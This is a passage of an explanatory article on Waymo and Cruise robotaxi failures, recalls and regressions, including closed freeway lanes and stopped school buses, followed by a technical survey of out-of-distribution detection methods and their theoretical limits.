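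All three hazards are hard for sensors to pick out. A wire is thin, and wet concrete is grey, flat and level with the road. Most of a pit lies below the sensor's line of sight. If a laser sensor is 2 metres above the ground and a pit 2 metres wide starts 30 metres ahead, a beam that just clears the near edge drops only another 13 centimetres before it reaches the far wall. The sensor gets returns from that thin strip at the top of the wall and none from below it, so the pit may look like a small gap in the data. At 10 metres the visible strip is 40 centimetres tall and easier to detect, but the car has less room to brake.

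Still, the fact that a hazard is hard to detect doesn't prove that the sensors missed it. The Cruise cars also had other clues. Tape closed off the wires, and city officials said that cones and workers with flags marked the concrete. A car may detect tape but treat it as light enough to drive through, which would repeat the pole error with a less solid object. It may also measure the surface of wet concrete accurately but classify it as road. For the Chongqing pit, the public evidence does not show whether the car missed the hole, ignored a barrier or followed a path it wrongly classified as open.

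Complete misses may really be less common than misjudgements, because lidar measures the shape of a solid object even if the software can't classify it. But misses are also easier to overlook, because if the car gets through by luck, the log looks like an ordinary drive. A misjudged hazard appears in the software's output, so a company can search for similar cases afterwards.

Successful responses are just as hard to confirm. Traffic Technology Today reported that a Waymo car stalled on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin in early May 2026 because of water on the road. If the software stopped it on purpose, the car did what the Waymo car in San Antonio should have done two weeks earlier. But witnesses said that human drivers in the next lane got through easily, so it may have been too cautious. The dark traffic lights that Waymo's cars got through during the San Francisco power cut are a better-documented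 success.

### How many cases would a novelty alarm have caught?

Suppose each car had carried a pure novelty alarm. It would flag any scene that looked unlike the training data and make the car slow down, stop if necessary and ask for help. It would not improve the car's detection, forecasts or choices. The last column of the table gives an estimate of whether this alarm would have prevented the failures in the six recalls.

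| Case | What the car detected | What went wrong | Remedy | Would a novelty alarm have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood, San Antonio, 2026 | Possibly impassable water | Wrong action, perhaps after misjudging the depth | Weather and map restrictions, later software updates | Probably not |
| Utility pole, Phoenix, 2024 | The pole | Misjudged the harm from hitting it | New software and map | No |
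| Chains and gates, 2022–2024 | Unclear | Missed, misjudged or wrong action | New software | Unclear |
| Towed pickup, Phoenix, 2023 | The pickup | Misjudged its future motion | New software | Probably |
| Articulated bus, San Francisco, 2023 | Both sections, then only the rear | Misjudged the motion of the hidden section | New software | Probably not |
| Traffic officer, recalled 2026 | The officer, until something blocked the view | Apparently moved off too soon | New software | Possibly |

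The towed pickup is the only case well suited to a novelty alarm. It travelled at a strange angle for at least several minutes, so an alarm would have had something unusual to detect and time to react. The traffic officer is a weaker case. An alarm might have held the car in place as soon as someone started directing traffic by hand, but the car had apparently understood the officer and needed only to remember the order. For the chains and gates, the answer depends on which collisions involved a barrier the car had missed, because an alarm would probably not go off if the software's output showed an empty driveway.

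That leaves one probable success for the alarm in six recalls, or three if both doubtful cases count as successes. Six recalls are too few and too unrepresentative to give a rate. The count would miss novel hazards that cars handled badly without a recall, and the Cruise wires might have been a good match if more were known about them.

The count also depends on what "novel" means. If it means any difference from training that affects the right action, nearly all these cases were novel in hindsight. More training on poles in alleys would presumably have led the software to avoid them, and a perfect alarm would have flagged that gap in training. But a real alarm can use only what the car can measure beforehand, and a wooden pole in an alley looks much like any other pole. In the flood case, the software had already produced a specific warning about the water, so a general warning that the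 scene was unusual would have added little. A rule to stop short of any water the car might not be able to cross would have been more useful.

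## Why do some failures come back after the software has been fixed?

Two of Waymo's defects came back after the company updated every affected car. Its robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes in spring 2026, got new software in June, and entered closed lanes again in the autumn. They also drove past stopped school buses in autumn 2025, got a fix that November, and kept passing them during the winter.

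### Closed freeways, April to November 2026

On April 11, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on April 19. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, these zones were planned in advance, so the company could in principle have known about them. Its Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its awareness of and response to closures.

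On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction. They were already on the freeway, and had not passed a closed ramp, when they drove between the cones that separated their lane from the closed one. Waymo said the software had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A passenger, Elliot Slade, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car started "freaking out" near a merge. His account fits the first explanation, in which the software detected the merging traffic and treated the coned-off lane as a way to avoid it.

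Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. In the first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on June 17, Waymo promised only better performance around construction zones. In the amended version of July 2, it specified that the new software recognised freeway construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned closures and to let remote assistants do more if a car entered one anyway. Installation began on June 16, cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and the last vehicle got the update on June 29.

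The next known entries came between October 1 and November 6, when there were at least eight, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. On November 6, Waymo released an update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three more cars drove into a closed stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The recall report dates this to November 9, according to Rivers, so the update probably failed within three days of its release. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, instead gives November 5, which would put the incident before the update.

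That same week, a Waymo car tried to overtake California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic in all lanes. The car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesperson called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. When the order became public on November 17, Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide. Two days later it filed a recall for the same 4,488 vehicles covered by the traffic-officer recall. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries and told Claims Journal it was still working on a remedy. At the end of November there was no final fix, and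 the recall relied on keeping the cars off freeways.

### How a better prediction led cars past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had been able to do this, until a software release dated August 20, 2025 interfered. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA explains the failure in unusual detail:

1. The software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses.
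2. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to clear the way, while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Most cars had the release by mid-September. In the first known case, on September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all between September 25 and November 14. Its engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. The formal recall of 3,067 vehicles followed in December.

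The violations continued. An Austin school district official told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by December 1 (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then passed it after a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

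In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether the company's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

"Most" is hard to interpret because the total is hidden, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between the fix and the query. If the count covers that whole time, a majority after the fix means that the weekly rate stayed above about a quarter of its earlier level. The fix could still have cut the rate by almost three-quarters, though a company would want a much larger drop from a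 finished repair. The rate per car could have fallen further, because the fleet grew. Schools may also have checked their bus cameras more carefully once the story was in the news, which would raise the later count.

### A repair may cover only the known variant

A human driver who understands that a road is closed will stay off it whether a sign, a row of cones or a line of patrol cars marks the closure. Driving software may have to learn each of these as a separate pattern. If engineers replay the seven Bay Area entries in simulation and adjust the software until it stays out of the closed lane every time, they have good evidence that it can handle those seven scenes, but weaker evidence that it can handle a closure with wider gaps between the cones, or one at night with a lorry hiding the first few.

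The change from April to May fits this explanation well. After the Phoenix entries, Waymo focused on knowing about closures and responding to them. Knowing in advance that a ramp is closed can keep a car from taking it, but does little to help a car that is already on the freeway and drives between two cones.

Why the failure recurred between May and November is less certain. The cars that entered US 101 near Burlingame also drove into a coned-off area, so they may have repeated the May failure almost exactly. Waymo blamed "unusual circumstances" but did not describe them publicly. The traffic break was clearly a different variant, since moving police cars closed the road and there were no cones to recognise. The California DMV seems to want evidence about the whole class of hazards. According to Potter, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones,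 emergency vehicles and other road hazards.

A violation can also have several independent causes. The November 2025 fix removed one reason for a waiting car to pass a school bus, but even a perfect fix for that defect would not have prevented the January violation, which was caused by a remote assistant's wrong answer. NHTSA will examine the causes of the later incidents in its query. Until it reports, nobody outside Waymo and the agency can tell how many came from the original defect.

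### An update can break behaviour that worked

Programmers call a fault like the school-bus one a regression, meaning that a change breaks something that worked before. This could happen even if the new prediction method was more accurate than the old one.

In a hypothetical example, a car moves out of a bus's way if it estimates a probability above 30% that the bus is trying to leave and the car is blocking it. The old prediction method was slow to recognise when a bus was about to leave, and gave a waiting school bus a probability of 5%. The new method detects earlier signs of departure and gives the same bus 40%. Its forecasts are better on average, because many buses that show those signs do leave soon. But 40% is above the threshold, so the car drives past children who are still getting on.

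A test of the prediction method alone would show an improvement. Engineers would find the fault only by testing the whole system in front of a stopped school bus and waiting long enough to see whether the car moved off. The fault behind the Cruise car's collision with an articulated bus also came from a recent software release.

It is risky to treat a repair as permanent because any later release can cause a regression by disturbing it, even one that fixes something else. Waymo's June recall covered only its fifth-generation driving system, while its autumn recall covers both the fifth and sixth generations. The company has not said whether the repair carried over fully to the newer system. A regression is therefore one possible reason for the autumn entries, but there is no direct evidence for it.

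### The same mistake in many cars

The recall reports and press accounts list 24 cases of robotaxis entering closed freeway lanes: six in Phoenix in April, seven in the Bay Area in May, and eleven in the autumn. Fifteen of them happened on just three days.

Identical software makes clusters of failures likely, as the two collisions with the towed pickup suggested. Suppose ten cars approach each of 100 closures, and 1% of all approaches end with a car in the closed lane, for about ten entries in total. If the cars' mistakes were independent, those entries would be scattered, and the chance of five or more cars entering any particular closure would be about one in 40 million. But if the software either handles a closure or fails at it, whichever car arrives, all ten entries could happen at a single closure. The road crew there would face ten cars instead of one, even though the average rate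 is the same in both cases.

Real failures fall between these extremes, because cars arrive in different traffic and from different angles. A closure marked badly enough to mislead human drivers could also produce a cluster, and Waymo does not say in its reports whether any human drivers took the same path. Still, five entries in one day and seven in another are hard to explain as independent failures.

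Correlation also changes how investigators should treat a single report. One human driver who misunderstands the school-bus law will meet a few buses a day, while a fleet whose software makes the same mistake will meet buses all over several cities every morning. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened the original school-bus investigation after one incident in the news. The agency considered other cases likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, Waymo's cars drove some 16 million miles between the first known school-bus event and the end of the repair.

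A shared driver also has an advantage, because once one car enters a closed lane, the company could in principle block that stretch for every other car. But there were seven entries on May 18 and three on November 9, so unless the cars entered within moments of each other, the company either blocked the stretch too late or did not block it at all.

### Four kinds of remedy

Waymo has used four main kinds of remedy, often together.

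| Remedy | Example | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better recognition, probably through retraining | Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | Can carry over to scenes that nobody listed | Hard to know how far it carries over |
| Changed priorities | Staying still for a school bus, November 2025 | Corrects the choice directly | Works only if the car has recognised the situation |
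| Map edits | Hard road edges near utility poles, 2024 | Can work even if the software misjudges the scene | Covers only known places |
| Narrowing the operational design domain | No freeway driving, May and November 2026 | Works at once, without a diagnosis | Takes away service |

Retraining means adjusting a neural network with further examples, such as recordings of the closures the cars had entered. It is the usual way to improve recognition, although Waymo has not disclosed whether it retrained its software here. Changing priorities can backfire if a rule goes too far. For example, a car that always gives construction zones more weight than other hazards might brake hard for a few stray cones with a lorry close behind.

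Narrowing where and when the cars drive comes first mainly because it is fast. To repair the software, engineers must find out why the cars entered the closed lanes, then write, test and install a change. In the spring, four weeks passed between the Bay Area entries and the start of installation. Keeping the cars off freeways took one day and would have worked whatever the cause was. Waymo did the same in the flood recall, setting weather and map limits first and changing the software later. A regulator can also easily check a limit like the freeway ban, because any car on a freeway violates it.

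The freeway pause affects passengers first. Freeway access had let them ride 45 miles from around San Francisco's City Hall to the San Jose airport, as Police1 described when the service expanded. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. Its cars can still make some of these trips on ordinary streets, but more slowly.

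Restricting where robotaxis drive may also move risk elsewhere. American freeways generally have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, partly because they have no crossings or pedestrians. A robotaxi that takes city streets instead avoids freeway closures but meets more cyclists, junctions and school buses. While its fleet stays off freeways, Waymo also collects less experience of the hazard it is trying to handle. Its freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel replace only part of that experience.

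Some hazards, such as school buses, appear on ordinary streets all over a city, so Waymo could not have avoided them by excluding particular areas. It could have restricted its operating hours instead. The Austin school district asked it to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka (2025) asked the company in an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

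In hindsight this was probably the wrong decision. The January 12 violation happened at about 7:55 a.m., when the requested limit would have kept the car off the road. Waymo would have lost a few busy hours of service a day in one city until it had evidence from real school runs that the fix worked. The company had a reasonable counterargument, since human drivers pass school buses too, and five passed the same bus that morning. But Waymo could have kept its own cars off the road at those hours, which a school district can't do with all human drivers.

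### Does patching work in the end?

The best argument for patching is that a company can correct every car at once and keep the correction in future cars. None of Waymo's later recalls described so far involves a utility pole or a pickup towed at an angle. Both repairs seem to have worked, although those hazards may just be rare.

The school-bus record also gives some support. Waymo told reporters that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The defect had produced 12 citations in about seven weeks in 2025. At that rate, about 34 more would have followed over the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. Zero is a large drop, especially for a growing fleet. But citations are an incomplete measure, since the first known event did not lead to one, and police or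 schools may have changed how they issue them. If the improvement is real, it also came months after the November fix, so later changes may account for much of it.

Supporters of patching also point to simulation, which lets engineers test rare events without waiting for them on the road. In February 2026, Waymo announced its World Model, which builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates artificial driving scenes as both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change a scene by describing what they want, rearranging the road and the traffic, or altering how the car drives. Waymo's examples included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac.

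Simulation could help with all three ways failures return. Engineers could generate a thousand variations of one recorded road closure, with different cones, light and traffic. They could run every new release through the same scenes to catch regressions. Because the simulated car runs the same software as the fleet, a single simulated failure can reveal a mistake that thousands of cars would make.

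Waymo announced its World Model simulator two months before the first Phoenix entry, yet its cars still mishandled closures in spring and autumn. Perhaps nobody simulated the right kind of closure, or the simulated closures were easier than the real ones. The simulator also needs correct labels to grade the car against, because if the engineers' test labels a coned-off lane as open, the car will pass by driving into it.

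Waymo's cars had encountered many stopped school buses, so ordinary recordings could have supplied the test scenes. Waymo more likely had trouble foreseeing that a change to motion prediction needed a long test in front of a stationary bus, or making the simulated bus behave enough like a real one to trigger the mistake.

Clustered failures also make it harder to prove that a repair has worked. If cars make *n* independent approaches to closures without entering one, we can be 95% confident that the true entry rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in 10,000, Waymo would need about 30,000 approaches without an entry. A large fleet could collect those quickly. But if they took place at only 300 closures, and the software tends to get the same result each time at a given closure, they would be worth little more than 300 independent tests, which would support a limit of only about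 one in 100. Sending more cars past the same closures would barely lower that limit. Waymo would need to test the software at many more kinds of closure, on real roads or in simulations that it has checked against real roads.

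## How can a machine tell that it faces something unlike its training data?

Waymo changed its software only after its cars had entered closed lanes. An out-of-distribution detector should raise an alarm the first time a hazard appears, even if nobody anticipated it. Researchers have developed most of these detectors for neural networks that sort photographs into a fixed set of classes, and the methods are easiest to explain in that setting.

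### A score and a threshold

Engineers treat the training inputs x₁, …, xₙ as random draws from one source. They use these inputs to build a score s(x), which should be higher the less familiar the input x is, and they choose a threshold λ. The detector raises an alarm if s(x) ≥ λ.

A data source is unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution" in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), if almost all of its inputs fall where the training source produces almost none. A photograph of a car is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on animals. A blurred photograph of a dog should count as familiar, because the network ought to recognise the dog anyway. Every method tested in the paper had trouble once the familiar images included blurred or restyled ones. A robotaxi's detector would face the same difficulty with raindrops on a camera.

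Two rates describe how well a detector works. The true alarm rate, or detection rate, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that set off the alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that do. Lowering λ tends to raise both.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold λ changes. The area under it equals the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with a tie counting as half. If two unfamiliar inputs score 0.3 and 0.9, and three familiar ones score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for guessing.

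The other common measure, FPR@95, is calculated at a single threshold, but researchers define it in two ways. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as the ones to find, so they use it to mean the false alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. In many other papers, the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which holds the false alarm rate at 5%, and FPR@95 is the miss rate, or the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector also accepts.

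A false alarm rate of 5% would be far too high for a car. If the detector checked one scene a second, it would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. Most of its alarms would also be false, because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those while raising false alarms on 5% of the rest. In a million scenes it would raise 95 true alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 527 would be real. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it ignores how rare unfamiliar inputs are, as Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

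### Scores from the network's outputs

A classifier produces one raw output zₖ for each class k. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest detector, which raises an alarm when the highest of these probabilities is low. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and used photographs of scenes as the unfamiliar inputs. The detector reached an AUROC of 95%. But the probability itself is a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its highest probability averaged 91%. The detector still reached an AUROC of 90% on that test because most real digits scored even higher.

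Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the highest probability with the energy, a quantity borrowed from physics. In its simplest form it is

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Lower energy means a more familiar input, so E(x) can serve directly as the score s(x).

Suppose a network has three classes (car, cyclist and pedestrian) and outputs (6, 0, 0) for one image and (11, 5, 5) for another. For the first image, the exponentials of the outputs are about 403.4, 1 and 1, which add up to 405.4. The highest probability is 403.4/405.4, or about 0.995, and the energy is −log 405.4, or about −6.0. For the second image, every output is 5 higher, which multiplies each exponential by about 148. The probability stays at 0.995 because this factor cancels out, but the energy falls to about −11.0.

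A detector based on the highest probability would rate the two images as equally familiar, so it would flag both or neither at any threshold. A detector based on energy would rate the first image as less familiar, and with a threshold of −8 it would flag only that one. In general, the logarithm of the highest probability equals the energy plus the largest raw output, so the softmax score depends only on the gaps between the raw outputs, not on their overall level.

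The level is useful because training raises the output for the correct class on familiar images, so the total across classes tends to be large. In one pair of images from Liu and colleagues, the familiar and foreign images had highest probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of foreign images, using energy instead of the softmax score reduced the average share that a CIFAR-10 network wrongly accepted from 51% to 33%, with 5% of familiar images wrongly flagged. However, energy had a lower AUROC than the softmax score on two of the six sets. An energy detector might also flag an ordinary pedestrian in fog, because the image could produce weak outputs for every class.

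### Distance, disagreement and likelihood

Other detectors work on the network's internal features, the list of numbers h that it computes just before its outputs. Engineers record the average feature list μₖ for each class in the training data, and a matrix C that describes how the features vary around those averages. The Mahalanobis distance then measures how far a new input lies from the nearest class:

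d(x) = minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another, independent of it, has a standard deviation of 1. An input 10 units off in the first feature scores (10/10)² = 1, while an input 5 units off in the second scores (5/1)² = 25. A simpler variant skips the averages and uses the distance to the k-th nearest training example. It assumes less about the shape of the data, but searching a large training set for every new image takes time.

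Disagreement among several models gives a different kind of signal. Engineers train M networks on the same data from different random starting points. Where the data determine the answer, the networks should agree, and elsewhere they may diverge. One common score is

D(x) = H(average of p₁, …, p_M) − average of H(p₁), …, H(p_M)

where pₘ is now the full set of probabilities from network m, and H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If one of two networks gives a car a probability of 90% and the other gives it 10%, with a van as the only alternative, D is about 0.53 bits. If both give 50%, the average is the same but D is zero, because the networks agree that the image is ambiguous. The method costs M times as much computing, and networks that learned from the same images can share a blind spot and agree on a wrong answer.

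The last family of methods models the inputs themselves, without a classifier. A generative model learns a probability density p(x) for images, and the score is −log p(x), so improbable images score high and are flagged as novel. A related method trains a network to compress an image and rebuild it as x̂, and uses the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² as the score. A network trained only on familiar images should rebuild unfamiliar ones badly.

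A generative model can assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on, which makes likelihood an unreliable test for novelty. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that models trained on CIFAR-10's pictures of dogs, trucks and horses gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images.

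A biased coin shows how an input unlike the training data can still have a high likelihood. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet anyone who saw that sequence would suspect a different coin. Typical sequences have about 600 heads. Each is far less likely than all heads, but there are so many of them that nearly every real sequence is one. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed that images behave the same way. Its test checks whether an input's likelihood is close to the usual value, so it also flags inputs whose likelihood is too high. The test solved several of the difficult cases, but not all.

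### Why no detector catches every unknown

All these methods have to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones after seeing examples of only the familiar ones. A classifier learns features that distinguish its training classes, and those features may be useless for recognising anything else. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could flag dogs. It reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required a feature that separates dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in the network's feature space.

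One criticism of output and distance scores is that neither directly measures whether an input is unlike the training data, which is what engineers want to know. Output scores measure how unsure the network is about which known class to pick, and distance scores measure how unusual the input's features are. An output score can therefore flag a blurry animal that could be a cat or a dog, even though both are familiar, and a distance score can miss an unfamiliar object whose features resemble a cat's.

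To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on both familiar and foreign images, which gave it an unfair advantage. On the harder tests it still could not fully separate them, so a better distance formula could not have done so either. They also restricted the Mahalanobis method to the features that best separated a particular set of foreign images from familiar ones. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But features chosen for one set made detection worse on others, so engineers would need to know which foreign images to expect before choosing features.

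In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined whether better methods could ever remove this limit. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate. The algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources in a given collection, however common the unfamiliar inputs are. They proved that detection is not learnable if the collection contains all possible pairs.

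The proof relies on overlap between familiar and novel inputs. For example, a shallow puddle and a deep flood may produce the same image from a distance. Suppose the training data contain puddles but no floods. If 10% of such images later turn out to be floods, the best rule is to accept them all, which is wrong 10% of the time. If 90% are floods, the best rule is to flag them all, which is also wrong 10% of the time. Because the training data are identical in both cases, the algorithm must produce the same rule for both, and either rule is wrong 90% of the time in one of them.

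Removing the overlap does not solve the problem. A new image that matches none of a million training images may come from the familiar source or a foreign one, and the training data fit both explanations equally well. Fang and colleagues proved that even without overlap, detection is not learnable if the algorithm chooses from a set of rules of limited complexity, as ordinary neural networks do, and some mild conditions hold. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for AUROC.

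In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) let the algorithm choose any rule and collect as many examples as each source required. Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs did not overlap, detection remained impossible in general. It became possible when they assumed that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as it collects more examples.

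If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of limited size, some fixed number of examples is always enough, but that number can be very large. Dividing each feature's range into ten steps gives 100 cells for two features and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred, and the detector may need an example in or near each cell that familiar inputs occupy.

These theorems rule out a detector that works against every possible unknown, but they do not show that detectors fail on the unknowns a given system will meet. Fang and colleagues advise designing different detectors for different situations. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do reasonably well because real data are easier to handle than the worst case. A loose parade balloon probably satisfies the gap assumption, but an odd row of cones may not.

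### A guarantee for false alarms

Conformal prediction addresses part of the problem. It turns any score into a detector whose false alarm rate is guaranteed not to exceed a chosen limit, α. Engineers compute the scores of N familiar inputs that they did not use in training, called the calibration set, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The detector flags any new input that scores above the threshold. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) uses this threshold rule with a group of networks.

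With 999 calibration scores and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. A new familiar input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, and it triggers the alarm only if it ranks in the top ten. The chance of that is at most 1%, whatever the score measures and however the data are distributed.

The argument requires the new input and the calibration inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change how probable the data are. Novelty breaks this assumption. Conformal prediction is more commonly used to give a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, and that guarantee fails if the true class is not among the options. A detector's alarm tests whether the assumption is broken, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains.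 But the detector's guarantee covers only familiar inputs and does not limit how many unfamiliar ones it misses. A detector that scored every image at random would keep its false alarms to 1% but would also catch only about 1% of unfamiliar images.

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that tight control of false alarms often reduces detection power. According to *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), the usual guarantee limits the false alarm rate only on average across the calibration sets engineers might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, developed a stricter guarantee that holds for the set actually drawn.

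Ordinary changes in driving conditions also make novelty detection harder for a robotaxi. If engineers calibrate a detector in summer, wet leaves and low sun may push its false alarm rate well above 1% in November, even though the car can drive safely in those conditions. Recalibrating more often would help, but someone has to check that the new calibration set contains only familiar scenes.

### Which methods lead in 2026

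In 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found that none was best overall. The nearest-neighbour distance did very well on small images but had no clear advantage on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The plain Mahalanobis distance did badly there, with an AUROC of 55% on images that resembled the known classes but did not belong to them, compared with 76% for the simple softmax score.

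*Mahalanobis++* (2025) showed that the Mahalanobis distance depended heavily on the length of the feature vector h, so an unfamiliar image with a short vector could pass as familiar. Its small correction is to divide each vector by its length before measuring any distances. The corrected distance beat the nearest-neighbour method in every comparison in the paper.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent test. A search for mistakes in ImageNet's labels found 655 images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled as an electric ray. Human checkers had accepted these images, so they are hard to tell from the real classes. The paper tests 21 novelty detectors on eight classifiers, and Mahalanobis++ or a close variant came first on six of the eight. The best combination of detector and classifier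 still accepted 64.4% of the foreign images when it raised false alarms on 5% of familiar ones.

The results for one of the classifiers, EVA02-L, show how much the choice of test matters:

| Foreign images | Best of the 21 detectors | Share wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| iNat-OOD Plants | ViM | 1.2% |
| NINCO | Mahalanobis++ | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | NECO | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | NAC | 48.2% |
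| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Mahalanobis++ | 65.0% |

ViM combines features with outputs, while NECO and NAC use the network's internal activity in other ways. The table lists the best detector for each set, chosen after the fact. This makes all the figures look better than they would in practice, where engineers would have to choose a detector in advance. The last figure is based on only 655 images and could be off by about four points, which is far too little to explain the gap.

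*Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) presents a newer method, the Vendi Novelty Score, which measures how much more varied a class becomes when the new image is added to it. An unfamiliar object should add more variety to the cat class than another cat would. In tests against 11 other detectors, including a variant of Mahalanobis++, on two sets of small images and on ImageNet-1K, the score often came first, even with only 1% of the training data. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of features, rather than with the square as in Mahalanobis methods, which could matter on a car's computer. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not include it among their 21 detectors, so it is unclear which method would do better on the hardest images.

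The rankings may not carry over to other kinds of data. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several existing methods do well on some test sets and poorly on others, and does not claim that its own method ranks first on every set. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most detectors on everyday photographs. Comparing the methods fairly on other material, including medical images, required a search for new settings.

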